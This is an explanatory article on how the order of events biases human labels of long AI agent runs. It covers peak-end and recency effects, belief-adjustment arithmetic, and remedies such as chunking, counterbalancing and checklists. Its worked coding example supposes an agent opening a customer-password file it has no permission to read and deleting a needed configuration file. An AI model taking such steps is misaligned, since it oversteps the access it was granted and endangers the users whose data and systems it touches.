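# Labelling protocols that counter order effects when people judge long agent trajectories

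## Why the order of events can distort a label on a long agent run

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task one action at a time. It opens a file, runs a command or clicks a button, reads the result, and picks the next action. The full sequence of observations and actions on one task is called a trajectory, or run. Short runs have a dozen steps and long ones several hundred. Developers ask people to judge runs to find out which agents work and to train better ones. Each judgement produces a label, such as a score or a verdict of pass or fail. A labelling protocol is the set of rules that determines what raters see, in what order, and which questions they answer.

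A rater who has just read a run of two hundred steps does not remember them all equally well, and may give too much weight to the first or last few when judging the run. Psychologists use the term "order effect" for a change in judgement caused by the order in which a person sees the same material. A model trained on the labels also learns any such bias in them.

Suppose a coding agent does two eighty-step runs of the same task, adding a download button to an online shop's order page. In the early-break run, the agent deletes a configuration file at step 10, and the shop's tests stop working. It restores the file at step 20 and finishes with a working button and every test passing. In the bad-ending run, the agent works without a mistake for seventy-five steps, then rewrites code it didn't need to change, breaks two tests, and stops. Most people would prefer the early-break run, but it is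 harder to tell whether they would have good reasons for preferring it.

### How a label becomes a reward

In a pairwise choice, raters see two runs at the same task and say which is better. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for this format, which is that people find comparing easier than scoring and their answers vary less, partly because they need not keep a fixed scale in mind. Other protocols ask for an overall score, say from 1 to 5, or for a pass or fail. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently labelled each of about a thousand runs by agents that operate computers and phones. They read every screenshot, thought and action before giving a verdict, then scored the successful runs for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the task. An end-of-run rating is any single judgement that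 a rater gives after seeing the whole run.

Developers often convert one kind of label into another, which can enlarge a small order effect. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), panels of model judges score runs from 1 to 5, and the scores determine which run in a pair counts as better. Human annotators check a sample by choosing the better run themselves. *LH-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long business tasks, counts an expert rating of 3 or lower as a fail and 4 or higher as a pass. A poor last impression that lowers a run's rating by one point can therefore turn a pass into a fail.

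The developer then uses the labels to train a reward model, a second program that estimates how good people would find a piece of behaviour. For pairwise choices, the developer assumes that each rater has a hidden reward function that gives every step a number, and that the rater tends to pick the run with the higher total. This assumption is called the preference model. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting the numbers until the totals account for the raters' choices as well as possible. The agent is then trained with those numbers as its reward, which shifts it towards actions that score well. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the reward model simply learns to predict the verdict on a whole run. Even a small set of human labels can influence a large amount of training data. For example, in *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expanded a few human-labelled runs into 10,000 labelled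 ones to train a judge that supplies the reward in an agent's training.

Order can affect a label when a rater combines judgements of individual steps into a judgement of the whole run. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) describe the usual preference model's assumption that a person assesses each step independently and then sums the assessments accurately and without weighting. They defend this assumption as simple and mathematically convenient, but concede that it may describe human judgement poorly. Because nobody can know in advance which steps earned the rater's judgement, their own method spreads a run's estimated quality evenly over all its steps.

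In the coding example, a rater reacts strongly to the two broken tests and marks down the run that ends badly. That label also counts against the run's seventy-five sound steps and in favor of the other run's deletion at step 10. Random errors of this kind tend to cancel out over many comparisons, because sound steps also appear in runs that raters like, but a consistent bias does not cancel out. If raters regularly forgive early mistakes, fitting assigns too small a penalty to the faults typical of early steps, such as deleting a file before checking what depends on it, and training discourages those faults less than the raters themselves would want.

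### Primacy, recency and the peak-end pattern

Position weight is the influence a step has on the overall judgement because of where it falls in the run. It includes primacy, which is extra weight on the first steps, and recency, which is extra weight on the last.

Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues (2025) found a recency effect in *All's Eco-Friendly That Ends Eco-Friendly (If Remembered as Such)*. Thirty-two participants went through simulated shopping trips of three, five or seven choices. In the trips of interest, one choice carried a green or red environmental label and the rest carried yellow ones. Participants rated the same set of choices as friendlier to the environment when the green one came last rather than first, and as less friendly when the red one came last. In follow-up tests, participants remembered the later items better, and a filled delay before the rating shrank the effect,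 so the researchers attributed it to memory.

Other experiments have found that the beginning can matter more than the ending. *First impressions or good endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies in which 569 participants opened boxes that held sequences of objects of equal total value. People who gave their preferences soon afterwards strongly favoured boxes with the valuable objects at the start. After a night's delay, they liked boxes with the valuables clustered at the beginning, middle or end equally well. Raters of agent runs may therefore not always overweight the ending. The direction of the effect depends on the material, the timing and how people give their answers. The best-known attempt to predict it is the belief-adjustment model of Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), which *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews.

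The peak-end pattern is the more specific claim that people judge an extended episode largely by its most intense moment and its final moment, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which most of them still found painful, but less so. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) discuss adding up the experience over time as the simplest rule of evaluation, and under that rule extra pain can only make an episode worse.

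The pattern also holds for people who watch an episode rather than suffer it, and they are closer to annotators. Kahneman and colleagues report that doctors and nurses, too, went by the worst and final moments when they estimated how much discomfort a patient had felt during a colonoscopy.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's overall evaluation of it. The first episode predicted the evaluation less well, and duration hardly predicted it at all. But the plain average of all episodes did about as well as the peak and end. Because a bad ending also lowers the average, this kind of correlation can't show whether people give the ending more than its share of weight. Experiments can test this by moving the same content to a different position.

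Under the peak-end pattern, raters would judge the bad-ending coding run harshly because its worst moment is also its last. The early-break run has an equally alarming moment, but its good ending offsets it. *Alignment in Time* (2026) applies the same idea to agent design, proposing that agents use extra computing effort to recover from the worst moments and stabilise the end, rather than to keep every step equally good. The paper takes the human weighting from psychology, and its own evidence comes from simulations and tests with language models. Still, it suggests how an agent would behave if training rewarded whatever raters happen to remember.

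### When the end deserves its weight

People are often right to give the end of a run heavy weight. The shop's owner wanted a working button, and only the early-break run delivers one with all tests passing. Some protocols deliberately have people judge only the outcome. For the dataset in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), users cast 6,858 votes, each between two finished websites that agents had built. The dataset also includes the record of how each agent built its site, as a supplement to the votes.

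Even when people judge short clips of behaviour, they consider where the clip leaves the agent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared two explanations of people's choices between clips: partial return (the sum of rewards over the clip) and regret (how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available). The value of the situations at the start and end of a clip influenced people's choices, in addition to the sum of rewards. It is reasonable for a rater to prefer a clip that ends one move from the goal, since they are considering what comes next.

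Outcomes do not cover everything a rater should care about, though. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *OSWorld-Pro* that a check of the final result gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth, and that a capable agent can reach the right result by means nobody wants. A label on the whole run is supposed to reflect both how far the agent got and how it got there, and it does so less accurately when the rater gives too much weight to the end of the run.

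The weight that raters give an event because of its position is a distortion when they would judge the same content differently at another position, for no reason they would endorse. Kahneman and colleagues reason this way about the cold water. They call the students' choice of the longer trial a mistake because the students mentioned no advantage of it, and because they doubted that any student, offered a dry towel after the first minute, would have chosen to keep the hand in.

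Suppose the agent in each coding run opens a file of customer passwords that it shouldn't read, and does nothing further with it. This is equally bad at step 5 and at step 75, so if raters penalize it more at step 75, recency has distorted the label. The same is true of ten steps wasted in the wrong folder. But raters have good reason to judge broken tests differently depending on when they occur, because the agent has time to repair a fault at step 10 and hardly any at step 78.

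Testing for order effects is harder with agent runs than with shopping trips, because later steps in a run depend on earlier ones. An experimenter can put a green label first or last in a shopping trip and change nothing else. But the tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* have nine subgoals on average, and the agent must complete the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. Moving a step usually changes what happened, so a fair test needs events that don't affect later steps, like the glance at the password file.

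The right weight for each step also depends on what raters are asked to judge. The final state of the shop can decide nearly everything about whether a run passes or fails. When raters judge efficiency, which Sun and colleagues have annotators score separately, a wasted step should count the same wherever it occurs. If a protocol asks only for one overall judgement, each rater has to decide individually how to combine the two.

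### Three kinds of order

People who collect labels deal with order in three places, and a precaution against one kind does little against the others.

This section is about step order, the order of events inside a single run. Display order is which of two competing runs appears first, or on which side of the screen each appears. Session order is the order in which a rater works through many runs or pairs in a day.

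Most current safeguards address display order. *DSArena* (2026), where users vote between two complete data analyses, randomly assigns the competing models to positions A and B and hides their names until users vote. *LH-Bench* randomises left and right for every vote. *ArenaRL* (2026) has a model judge score each pair of runs twice, with the order of presentation swapped. Randomising or swapping positions cancels a preference for the left side or for whichever run came first. It does not change the order of steps within each run, so a run that ends badly still does so in either position.

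Bewley and Lecue distinguish the effect of the order in which runs are shown from the effect of the order of events within a run. They showed short videos of two runs side by side, so neither run came first. To counter the peak-end pattern within each video, they let the videos loop without a time limit so that participants could review every part. They hoped only that this would partly remedy the problem.

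The order in which a rater judges runs affects the labels because the rater's standards shift during the session. *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) reviews experiments in which judges graded filmed oral exams. Good exams earned an A in 11.5 per cent of cases when they came fifth in the series, and never when they came first. Unkelbach and Memmert favour the explanation that judges avoid extreme grades early on to leave room for later exams. Annotators notice such shifts in their own scoring. One who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) remarked that a string of highly subjective texts led to lower subjectivity scores for the texts after it. Shuffling the queue for each rater spreads this effect across runs, but doesn't change the order of events within a run.

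### Five remedies

Five remedies aim at step order itself. Four of them change what raters do, and the last corrects their labels afterwards.

| Remedy | What it involves | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterbalanced or reversed presentation | Different raters, or the same raters on different occasions, meet the parts of a run in different orders, so that order effects cancel on average. | Half the raters read the last twenty steps first. |
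| Chunking | Raters judge contiguous parts of the run, called segments, separately, and the developer combines the judgements. | Steps 1 to 20, with the deletion and its repair, get a rating of their own. |
| Running ratings | Raters give a judgement repeatedly or continuously while they watch or read. | The rating of the early-break run dips at step 10 and recovers at step 20. |
| Structured checklist | Raters answer a fixed list of specific questions about the run. | "Did the agent delete anything the shop needed?" and "Do all tests pass at the end?" |
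| Position weights in the preference model | Raters work as before. The developer estimates how much each part of a run counted in their choices and corrects the learned reward for it. | The fitted model allows for raters who gave the last five steps too much say. |

One of the three questions to ask about each remedy is how it changes order effects, including whether it replaces recency with primacy or gives the ending too little weight. Chunking, for example, helps with a related problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that preferences between whole runs leave it unclear which steps earned the label, and that shorter segments resolve this. But a rater who sees only steps 1 to 9 of the early-break run cannot know what happens next, and one who sees only steps 10 to 15 sees the disaster but not its repair.

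Wang and colleagues' annotators needed between 5 and 20 hours per task to label every step, so a protocol that requires a second reading would be expensive.

We still need to ask whether anyone has tried the remedy on feedback about trajectories. Much of the evidence on order effects comes from studies of shopping lists, exams and physical pain. Unlike someone rating the pain of holding a hand in cold water, an annotator can go back to step 10 before giving a verdict, so a remedy that works in pain studies may have less to correct in trajectory labelling.

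## What theory predicts for each remedy

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) describes how a person revises a judgement as evidence arrives piece by piece. The person shifts their current opinion part of the way in response to each new item, then starts from the shifted opinion when the next one comes. For someone rating an agent run, the opinion is their view of how well the agent is doing, and the items are the agent's steps, or the few events among them that the rater notices. Hogarth and Einhorn had in mind people weighing evidence about a single hypothesis, so predictions for agent runs are extrapolations. Under the model, some of the five remedies would reverse an order effect instead of removing it.

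### How an opinion moves from step to step

White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, give the model's main equation as

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the person's opinion after k items, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is the value they give item k by itself. R is the reference point they compare the item with. The adjustment weight wₖ, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the difference between s(xₖ) and R that is added to the opinion.

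The reference point R depends on how people encode evidence. In an evaluation task, the person judges whether each item counts for or against a claim such as "the agent did the job". R is zero, so items with positive values raise the opinion and items with negative values lower it. In an estimation task, the person judges how good each item is and moves their opinion towards that value. R is the current opinion, so the new opinion is a weighted average of the old opinion and the item's value. Hogarth and Einhorn associate adding with evaluation and with scales that run from negative to positive, and averaging with estimation and with scales that start at zero. A pass-or-fail verdict looks more like evaluation, and a score from 1 to 5 more like estimation.

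*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant in which R is the least strength a person finds acceptable, so a mildly good item that falls short of R can lower their opinion. Similarly, a rater who expects fast progress might mark an agent down for a small success.

The order effect comes from the rule for wₖ. When an item is at or below the reference point, wₖ = αSₖ₋₁. When it is above, wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁). The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to bad and good news respectively. Bad news therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and good news raises a low opinion more than a high one. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe the first half of this contrast rule in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, where the same disconfirming information has more impact when the anchor, or prior opinion, is larger.

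Suppose an evaluation task has both sensitivities at 1, a starting opinion of 0.5, a good item worth +0.4 and a bad item worth −0.4. If the good item comes first, the opinion rises by 0.5 × 0.4 to 0.70. The bad item then lowers it by 0.70 × 0.4, to 0.42. If the bad item comes first, the opinion drops to 0.30, and the good item lifts it by 0.70 × 0.4, to 0.58. The rater ends below or above the midpoint depending on which item came last.

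If a good item has strength a and a bad item has strength b, the final opinions under the two orders differ by a × b, whatever the starting opinion. Swapping the order of a mild success and a mild failure would change the final opinion by 0.01 if each had strength 0.1, compared with 0.64 for a major success and a major failure of strength 0.8 each. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports the same tendency in experiments, with greater recency when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Recency also persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task, which suggests that instructing annotators would not be enough.

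In the adding version, order has no effect when all the items point the same way. If two good items close fractions a and b of the remaining distance to 1, they leave (1 − a)(1 − b) of the original distance in either order. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, list this prediction alongside strong recency for mixed evidence, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies it to auditors. If this prediction held for agent runs, order effects would appear only in runs that mix successes with failures.

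The averaging version is less reassuring, because a protocol that asks for a quality score may produce order effects even in runs without mistakes. Suppose a rater starts at 0.5 and sees two good steps, worth 0.6 and 0.9. The final opinion is 0.71 if the better step comes last and 0.63 if it comes first.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is a useful benchmark because presentation order generally has no effect under it (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014, *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*). People do show order effects, but contrast is not necessarily the cause. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* attributes recency to people giving too little weight to what they already believed. Its participants saw eight beads one at a time and estimated the probability that the beads came from a particular hidden box.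 Their final estimates were higher when the supporting evidence came late than when they saw the mirror-image sequence. On this account, early steps in a trajectory lose influence because they are early, whether or not later steps conflict with them.

### What changes with length, complexity and response mode

In the model, a rater who gives one end-of-run rating adjusts their opinion only once. They start from their prior opinion or the first item, combine everything else into one impression, and move towards it. *Examining the Effects of Presentation Patterns, Orders, and Information Types* (Almilia, Hartono and colleagues, 2013) explains that this can reduce recency because the good and bad evidence offset each other before they affect the rater's opinion.

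The single adjustment can also produce primacy if the rater starts from the first item and doesn't move far enough from it. Suppose the first item is worth 0.9 and the rest average 0.1, or the reverse. In the averaging version with a sensitivity of 0.4, the rater ends at 0.61 when the good item comes first and at 0.39 when the bad one does. With a sensitivity of 1, the figures are 0.18 and 0.82, which is recency again. The direction of the effect depends on the rater's sensitivity, which the developer can't observe directly.

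People also pay less attention to new items as a series gets longer, which can turn recency into primacy. If the rater's sensitivity to the second item in the earlier example falls to a quarter, the opinion ends at 0.63 with the good item first and at 0.37 with the bad item first.

Baird and Zelin (2000), in *The Effects of Information Ordering on Investor Perceptions*, put the model's predictions into a table, counting a series as short if it has 12 items or fewer and as complex if it contains a lot of information or unfamiliar material. For evidence that mixes good and bad, the predictions are these:

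| Series | One judgement at the end | A judgement after each item |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Primacy | Recency |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Primacy | Primacy |

Baird and Zelin tested one of these predictions, primacy for a short, simple series with a single judgement at the end. They gave 92 part-time business students a company president's letter with six good and six bad statements. Students who read the good news first rated the company's past performance 4.04 out of 7 on average, and the others rated it 3.77. The difference was in the predicted direction but small.

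Which row an agent run belongs in depends on what counts as an item. If each of the eighty steps in the coding example is an item, the series is long and the model predicts primacy. But a rater may treat most steps as routine and register only the deletion, the repair and the final test results. The series is then short and probably complex, so the model predicts recency. The prediction of primacy for long series is doubtful in any case, since Pinsker found recency even among investors who read 40 items.

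White and colleagues object more generally that the model has many parameters, which researchers often have to set after seeing the results. They fitted it to data on how one rating affects the next, but an earlier version of the model had predicted no such effect. The equations are therefore more useful for showing how a remedy could go wrong than for predicting the size of an order effect.

### Running ratings

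For short, simple runs, the model predicts that running ratings replace primacy with recency, because raters form an opinion at each rating and the next event can contrast with it. In the other two rows of the table, running ratings leave the predicted direction unchanged. The model does not predict that they remove the order effect in any row, although they are an intuitive way to stop raters from forgetting the start of a run.

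The same running ratings can produce a recency effect or a primacy effect, depending on how the developer uses them. In the worked example, the rater gives 0.70 and then 0.42 when the good item comes first, and 0.30 and then 0.58 when the bad item comes first. A developer who keeps only the last rating will favour the run that ends well. One who averages the two ratings will favour the run that starts well, by 0.56 to 0.44, because the first item influences both ratings and the second item only one.

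Using the changes between ratings is more promising. The bad item lowers the opinion by 0.28 when it comes second and by 0.20 when it comes first. Dividing each drop by the opinion just before it, 0.70 or 0.50, gives 0.4 both times, which is the item's strength. So a developer who knew that raters followed the adding version with a sensitivity of 1 could undo the contrast exactly. An end-of-run rating does not allow this correction, because it records only the final opinion. In practice the developer would have to estimate each rater's sensitivity and find out whether each rater was adding or averaging.

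### Chunking

In the model, chunking counters order effects by resetting the rater's opinion before each chunk. If raters judge the good and bad parts of a run separately, starting from 0.5 each time, they rate them 0.70 and 0.30, and the mean is 0.50 in either order.

Rating segments separately works only if the rater judges each one afresh. A rater who reads the segments in order and carries an opinion of the agent from one to the next is giving running ratings at longer intervals. The developer can prevent this by giving the segments of a run to different raters, or by mixing segments from many runs in each rater's queue.

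Order effects can also persist within each segment. Dividing an eighty-step run into eight ten-step segments turns one long series into eight short ones. If the material is complex, the model predicts recency in each, so steps 10, 20, 30 and so on would receive extra weight. Varying the boundaries between raters would spread that weight across different steps. Shorter segments would reduce it but give raters less context.

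Combining the segment ratings is a larger difficulty. Suppose raters give 0.3 to any ten-step segment with a serious fault and 0.7 to every other segment. The first segment of the early-break run gets 0.3 because of the deletion at step 10, and the last segment of the bad-ending run gets 0.3 because of the broken tests. The other seven segments in each run get 0.7, so both runs average 0.65. But only the early-break run leaves the shop with a working button and all its tests passing. Equal weights remove the distortion, but they also remove the extra weight that the ending deserves.

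The developer could give the last segment more weight, but would then have to decide how much, which is the judgement that raters were already making badly. A cleaner approach is to ask for a separate rating of the final result and use the segment ratings only to assess how the agent reached it.

### Checklists

A checklist divides the judgement by question instead of by time. The rater decides whether the agent deleted anything important, whether it repaired the damage and whether the tests pass at the end, and the developer combines the answers with a fixed formula. A formula that subtracts two points for an unrepaired deletion does so whether the deletion happened at step 5 or step 75. The contrast rule doesn't apply, because the rater never updates an overall opinion.

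How well a checklist works depends on its questions. Raters can answer "Did the agent open the password file?" by checking the run. But "How careful was the agent overall?" is another end-of-run rating, so the model predicts the same order effects for it. A precise question also fixes the reference point. If the question is whether the agent ran the tests before finishing, raters don't need to rely on private standards of diligence that shift as they read.

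The model treats the value of each item as given, so it does not cover cases where a rater forgets an item. Raters who fill in a checklist from memory could still miss an early fault. Asking for the step number of any fault would make them check the record.

Checklists also introduce a new order, the order of the questions. White and colleagues describe a Gallup poll in which 50 per cent of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 per cent did when asked the same question about Al Gore first. Answers about an agent's final result could influence answers about its conduct in a similar way. But the questions, unlike the events in a run, are easy to shuffle.

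### The arithmetic of counterbalancing and reversal

Whether counterbalancing makes the raters' biases cancel depends on the shape of the position weights.

Suppose a run has n steps and raters give weight vᵢ to whatever they read in position i, with the weights adding up to 1. If half the raters read forwards and half read backwards, step i gets weight vᵢ from the first group and vₙ₊₁₋ᵢ from the second, so its average weight is (vᵢ + vₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)/2.

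If the weights rise in a straight line, this average is the same for every step. With five steps weighted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the weights of each step and its mirror image add up to 6, so every step averages 3 out of a total of 15, or one fifth.

Weights that rise more steeply do not cancel so neatly. Suppose they double at each step, as they would for a rater who always moved the opinion halfway towards the latest step. (Such a rater's starting opinion would keep a small weight too, which the calculation leaves out.) The results for five steps are:

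| Step | Weight when read forwards | Weight when read backwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

In this example, averaging the original and reversed orders reduces the heaviest step's weight from sixteen times the lightest's to about twice. But the middle is still underweighted, and more so in longer trajectories. With nine steps and the same doubling, the first and last steps count eight times as much as the middle one after averaging.

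Reversal removes only the difference in weight between a position and its mirror image, so it suits pure recency or pure primacy. It has no effect when the weights are already symmetrical, because a rater who overweights the beginning and the end equally, and neglects the middle, will do so in either direction.

Rotation solves that problem by putting each segment in every position equally often. With five segments A to E, the developer prepares the orders ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, and gives each to the same number of raters. Each segment's average weight is then a fifth, however the weights vary by position. But B still comes directly after A in four of the five orders, and the impression left by A may affect the rating of B. Brooks's *Counterbalancing for Serial Order Carryover Effects in Experimental Condition Orders* addresses such carryover with a method for generating sequences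 that balance which item follows which. For five segments, ten orders are enough for every segment to directly follow every other equally often.

Even when the average is right, the individual labels remain biased. In the worked example, one rater ends at 0.42 and another at 0.58. Their mean of 0.50 shows no order effect, but with a pass mark of 0.50, one rater fails the run and the other passes it. Anyone who doesn't know which order each rater saw would take this for ordinary disagreement.

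Averaging is even less dependable for pairwise choices. In the usual preference model, the chance that a rater picks run A over run B is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's total reward minus B's. Suppose order effects make d equal to 4 for raters who read forwards and −1 for those who read backwards. About 98 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second choose A, which is 63 per cent overall if the groups are the same size. Fitting the formula to that pooled figure gives a d of about 0.5, although the average of 4 and −1 is 1.5. Pooling the choices cancels part of the order effect but also hides much of the real difference between the runs.

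It is safer to have each rater read different runs in each direction than to have them read the same run both ways. Reading the same run twice would keep differences between raters out of the comparison, but the rater would already know how the run ends the second time. *Carryover Effects and Counterbalancing* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2015) also lists practice, fatigue and changed interpretation among the ways one condition can affect the next. If a rater works through four different runs in the order forwards, backwards, backwards, forwards, both directions have an average position of 2.5, so a steady drift in the rater's standards favours neither.

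### Why reversing an agent run changes its meaning

The arithmetic above depends on a step having the same value wherever the rater sees it, which is often untrue of agent runs. For example, restoring a configuration file is good if the agent has just deleted it but puzzling if the file was never missing.

Reversing the early-break run keeps the same steps but changes what the agent appears to do. The reversed run opens with a working button and every test passing. The agent then restores a file that is already there, deletes it ten steps later, and never puts it back. A rater who took this sequence literally would see the agent break the shop at the end, and would be right to mark it down.

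When raters read a trajectory in reverse, showing the original step numbers keeps them from mistaking the reading order for the order of events. But raters must then reorder the events in their heads, and their judgement may follow that reconstructed order rather than the reading order. If forward and reversed labels differ, the cause could be an order effect, a change of meaning or confusion, and the developer can't tell these apart from the labels alone.

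A milder version keeps most of the run in sequence but has half the raters read the last twenty steps first. Suppose an eighty-step run has four blocks of twenty steps, A to D, and each block a rater reads gets twice the weight of the one before. Raters who read A, B, C, D give the most weight to D, while those who read D, A, B, C give the most to C. Averaged over both groups, the weights for A to D are 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, so C counts most. Half the raters also learn how the run ends before they see how it began, and they may forgive the deletion at step 10 because they already know that the shop survived.

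A developer can reorder some parts of a trajectory without harm. A practical test is whether the agent could have done the two parts in the other order, seen the same things along the way and left everything in the same final state. For example, a shop owner might ask for a download button on the order page, a new phone number on the contact page and a spelling correction on the "about" page. These subtasks are independent, so the developer can show them in any of six orders while keeping the steps within each in sequence. The developer should still check for subtler links. If the agent finds out how to run the tests during the first subtask, it won't look that up again during the second, and a rater who reads the second subtask first may think that the agent guessed.

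Segments that make sense by themselves can also be suitable if the question is only about the segment. For example, a rater who hasn't seen the later steps can judge whether the agent checked for dependencies before deleting a file, but not whether the deletion mattered.

When each step depends on the one before it, the steps make sense only in their original order. The developer therefore cannot use counterbalancing and has to choose a remedy that leaves the run as it happened.

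### Position weights as a correction

Estimating position weights after the fact avoids the causal problem, because raters see the run in its real order. But the theory raises a doubt about using one fixed weight for each position. Fixed weights suit a rater whose judgment moves the same fraction of the way towards every new step. If that fraction is w, a step at position k in a run of n steps has weight w(1 − w)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which shrinks with distance from the end.

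Under the contrast rule, the weight also depends on content. In the worked example, a good first item adds 0.20 to the final opinion if only neutral steps follow it. If the −0.4 item follows, the first item adds 0.12, because a negative item lowers the opinion in proportion to its current level. A single weight for the first position can't fit both cases. The correction may still work on average if strong events are spread evenly across runs, but it will be off for eventful runs, where order effects are largest.

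### How many labels each design needs

The work a remedy requires depends on how many labels it needs and how much of the run each rater has to read. The minimums below are for a single eighty-step run, assuming eight segments and ten checklist questions.

| Design | Labels or answers | Steps read in total |
|---|---|---|
| One end-of-run rating | 1 | 80 |
| Forward and reversed reading by two raters | 2 | 160 |
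| Rotation of eight segments among eight raters | 8 | 640 |
| Separate segment ratings, without context | 8 | 80 |
| Separate segment ratings by eight raters, each reading from the start of the run | 8 | 360 |
| Running rating every ten steps | 8 | 80 |
| Checklist | 10 | 80, plus looking back |
| Position weights | 1, plus labels for estimating the weights | 80 |

Chunking requires much more reading when raters need context. If eight raters each see only their own ten steps, they read 80 steps in total. If each also reads everything that came before, the total is 10 + 20 + … + 80 = 360 steps, or four and a half times as much.

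When judges compare pairs of runs, reversing the reading direction doubles the number of labels needed to counter display order. Showing each pair in both left-right arrangements and both reading directions takes four labels instead of one, so a thousand pairs need four thousand labels. This assumes that judges always read both runs in a pair in the same direction.

A developer who only wants an unbiased average over many runs needs only one label per run, with the reading order chosen at random. The order effect then becomes extra noise. Suppose raters' scores ordinarily vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the reading order adds or subtracts 0.08, as in the worked example. The variance rises from 0.0100 to 0.0164, so the developer needs about 64 per cent more labels to estimate the average with the same precision. Random assignment doesn't help with a verdict on one particular run,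 because that run's only label has the full bias of whichever order its rater saw.

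## Experiments on people weighing evidence in sequence

Theory predicts that people who give a rating after every item can show recency on material where a single final rating would produce none. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested how the timing of ratings affects judgements of a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. In the first study, 159 online participants read a summary, four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence. The researchers varied which side's evidence came first. One group of 81 saw one piece at a time and estimated the probability of guilt after each. The other 78 saw each side's four pieces as a set and gave an estimate after each set. Both groups also gave a verdict with each estimate.

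Order made a large difference when participants rated every piece. Their final estimate of guilt averaged 0.67 when the prosecution evidence came last and 0.48 when the defence evidence did, and their verdicts also leaned towards the side whose evidence came last. Participants who rated each set showed no significant order effect in their estimates or their verdicts.

In the second study, 93 new participants rated the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a whole. Their final estimates averaged 61 per cent when the prosecution came last and 55 per cent when the defence did, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.28). Qiao and Lagnado conclude that the recency effect in their first study came from participants processing the last set of evidence one piece at a time. If the same holds for agent runs, frequent ratings do more harm near the end of a run than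 near its start.

The null result in the second study is less certain than the positive result in the first. The observed difference was in the direction of recency, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 points in the opposite direction to about 15 points towards recency. This excludes an effect as large as the 19 points in the first study, but not one half that size.

### Rating blocks instead of single items

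Researchers call the second kind of protocol "end-of-sequence", but Qiao and Lagnado's end-of-sequence group gave a rating between the two sets as well as one at the end. Nobody in the study gave only a final rating. For agent runs, the closest comparison is between rating after every step and rating after every segment, and the results favour rating after every segment.

The experiment only partly tests chunking, because participants rated the defendant's guilt on all the evidence so far instead of judging each set by itself. The belief-adjustment model still allows recency in that case, because people may treat each set as one large item. No recency appeared, which is mildly encouraging for protocols in which one rater reads a whole run in segments.

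Besides giving different numbers of ratings, the two groups saw the evidence differently. Participants who rated each set saw its four pieces together and could compare them before answering, while the others saw each piece alone. Either difference could explain the result. A developer who wants to copy the better condition should therefore both show several steps together and ask for one rating of them.

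A protocol without a detectable order effect may still produce poor judgements. Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if she were innocent. From these answers and each participant's previous estimate, they used Bayes' rule to calculate what the next estimate should have been. Participants who rated every piece stayed close to the calculated values at each stage. Those who rated whole sets also stayed close when the prosecution evidence came last, but when the defence evidence came last their average estimate was 0.50, while their own answers implied 0.63. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that participants may have found it hard to answer the likelihood questions about four pieces at once, or may have left out evidence that didn't fit their overall view of the case.

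Participants followed Bayes' rule fairly well at each stage but still showed strong recency, even though the rule gives the same answer in either order. Each calculation started from the participant's last estimate, so small deviations could accumulate over eight ratings. Participants may also have judged the same evidence to be stronger when it contradicted what they had just read. A developer who checks running ratings one at a time could therefore find every change reasonable and still get different final ratings from different orders.

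### How safe a single final judgement is

Qiao and Lagnado explain their null result with the story model, a theory of how jurors decide. It holds that people who judge all the evidence together fit it into one coherent account of what happened, so its order matters little. Experiments with auditors give less reason to rely on this.

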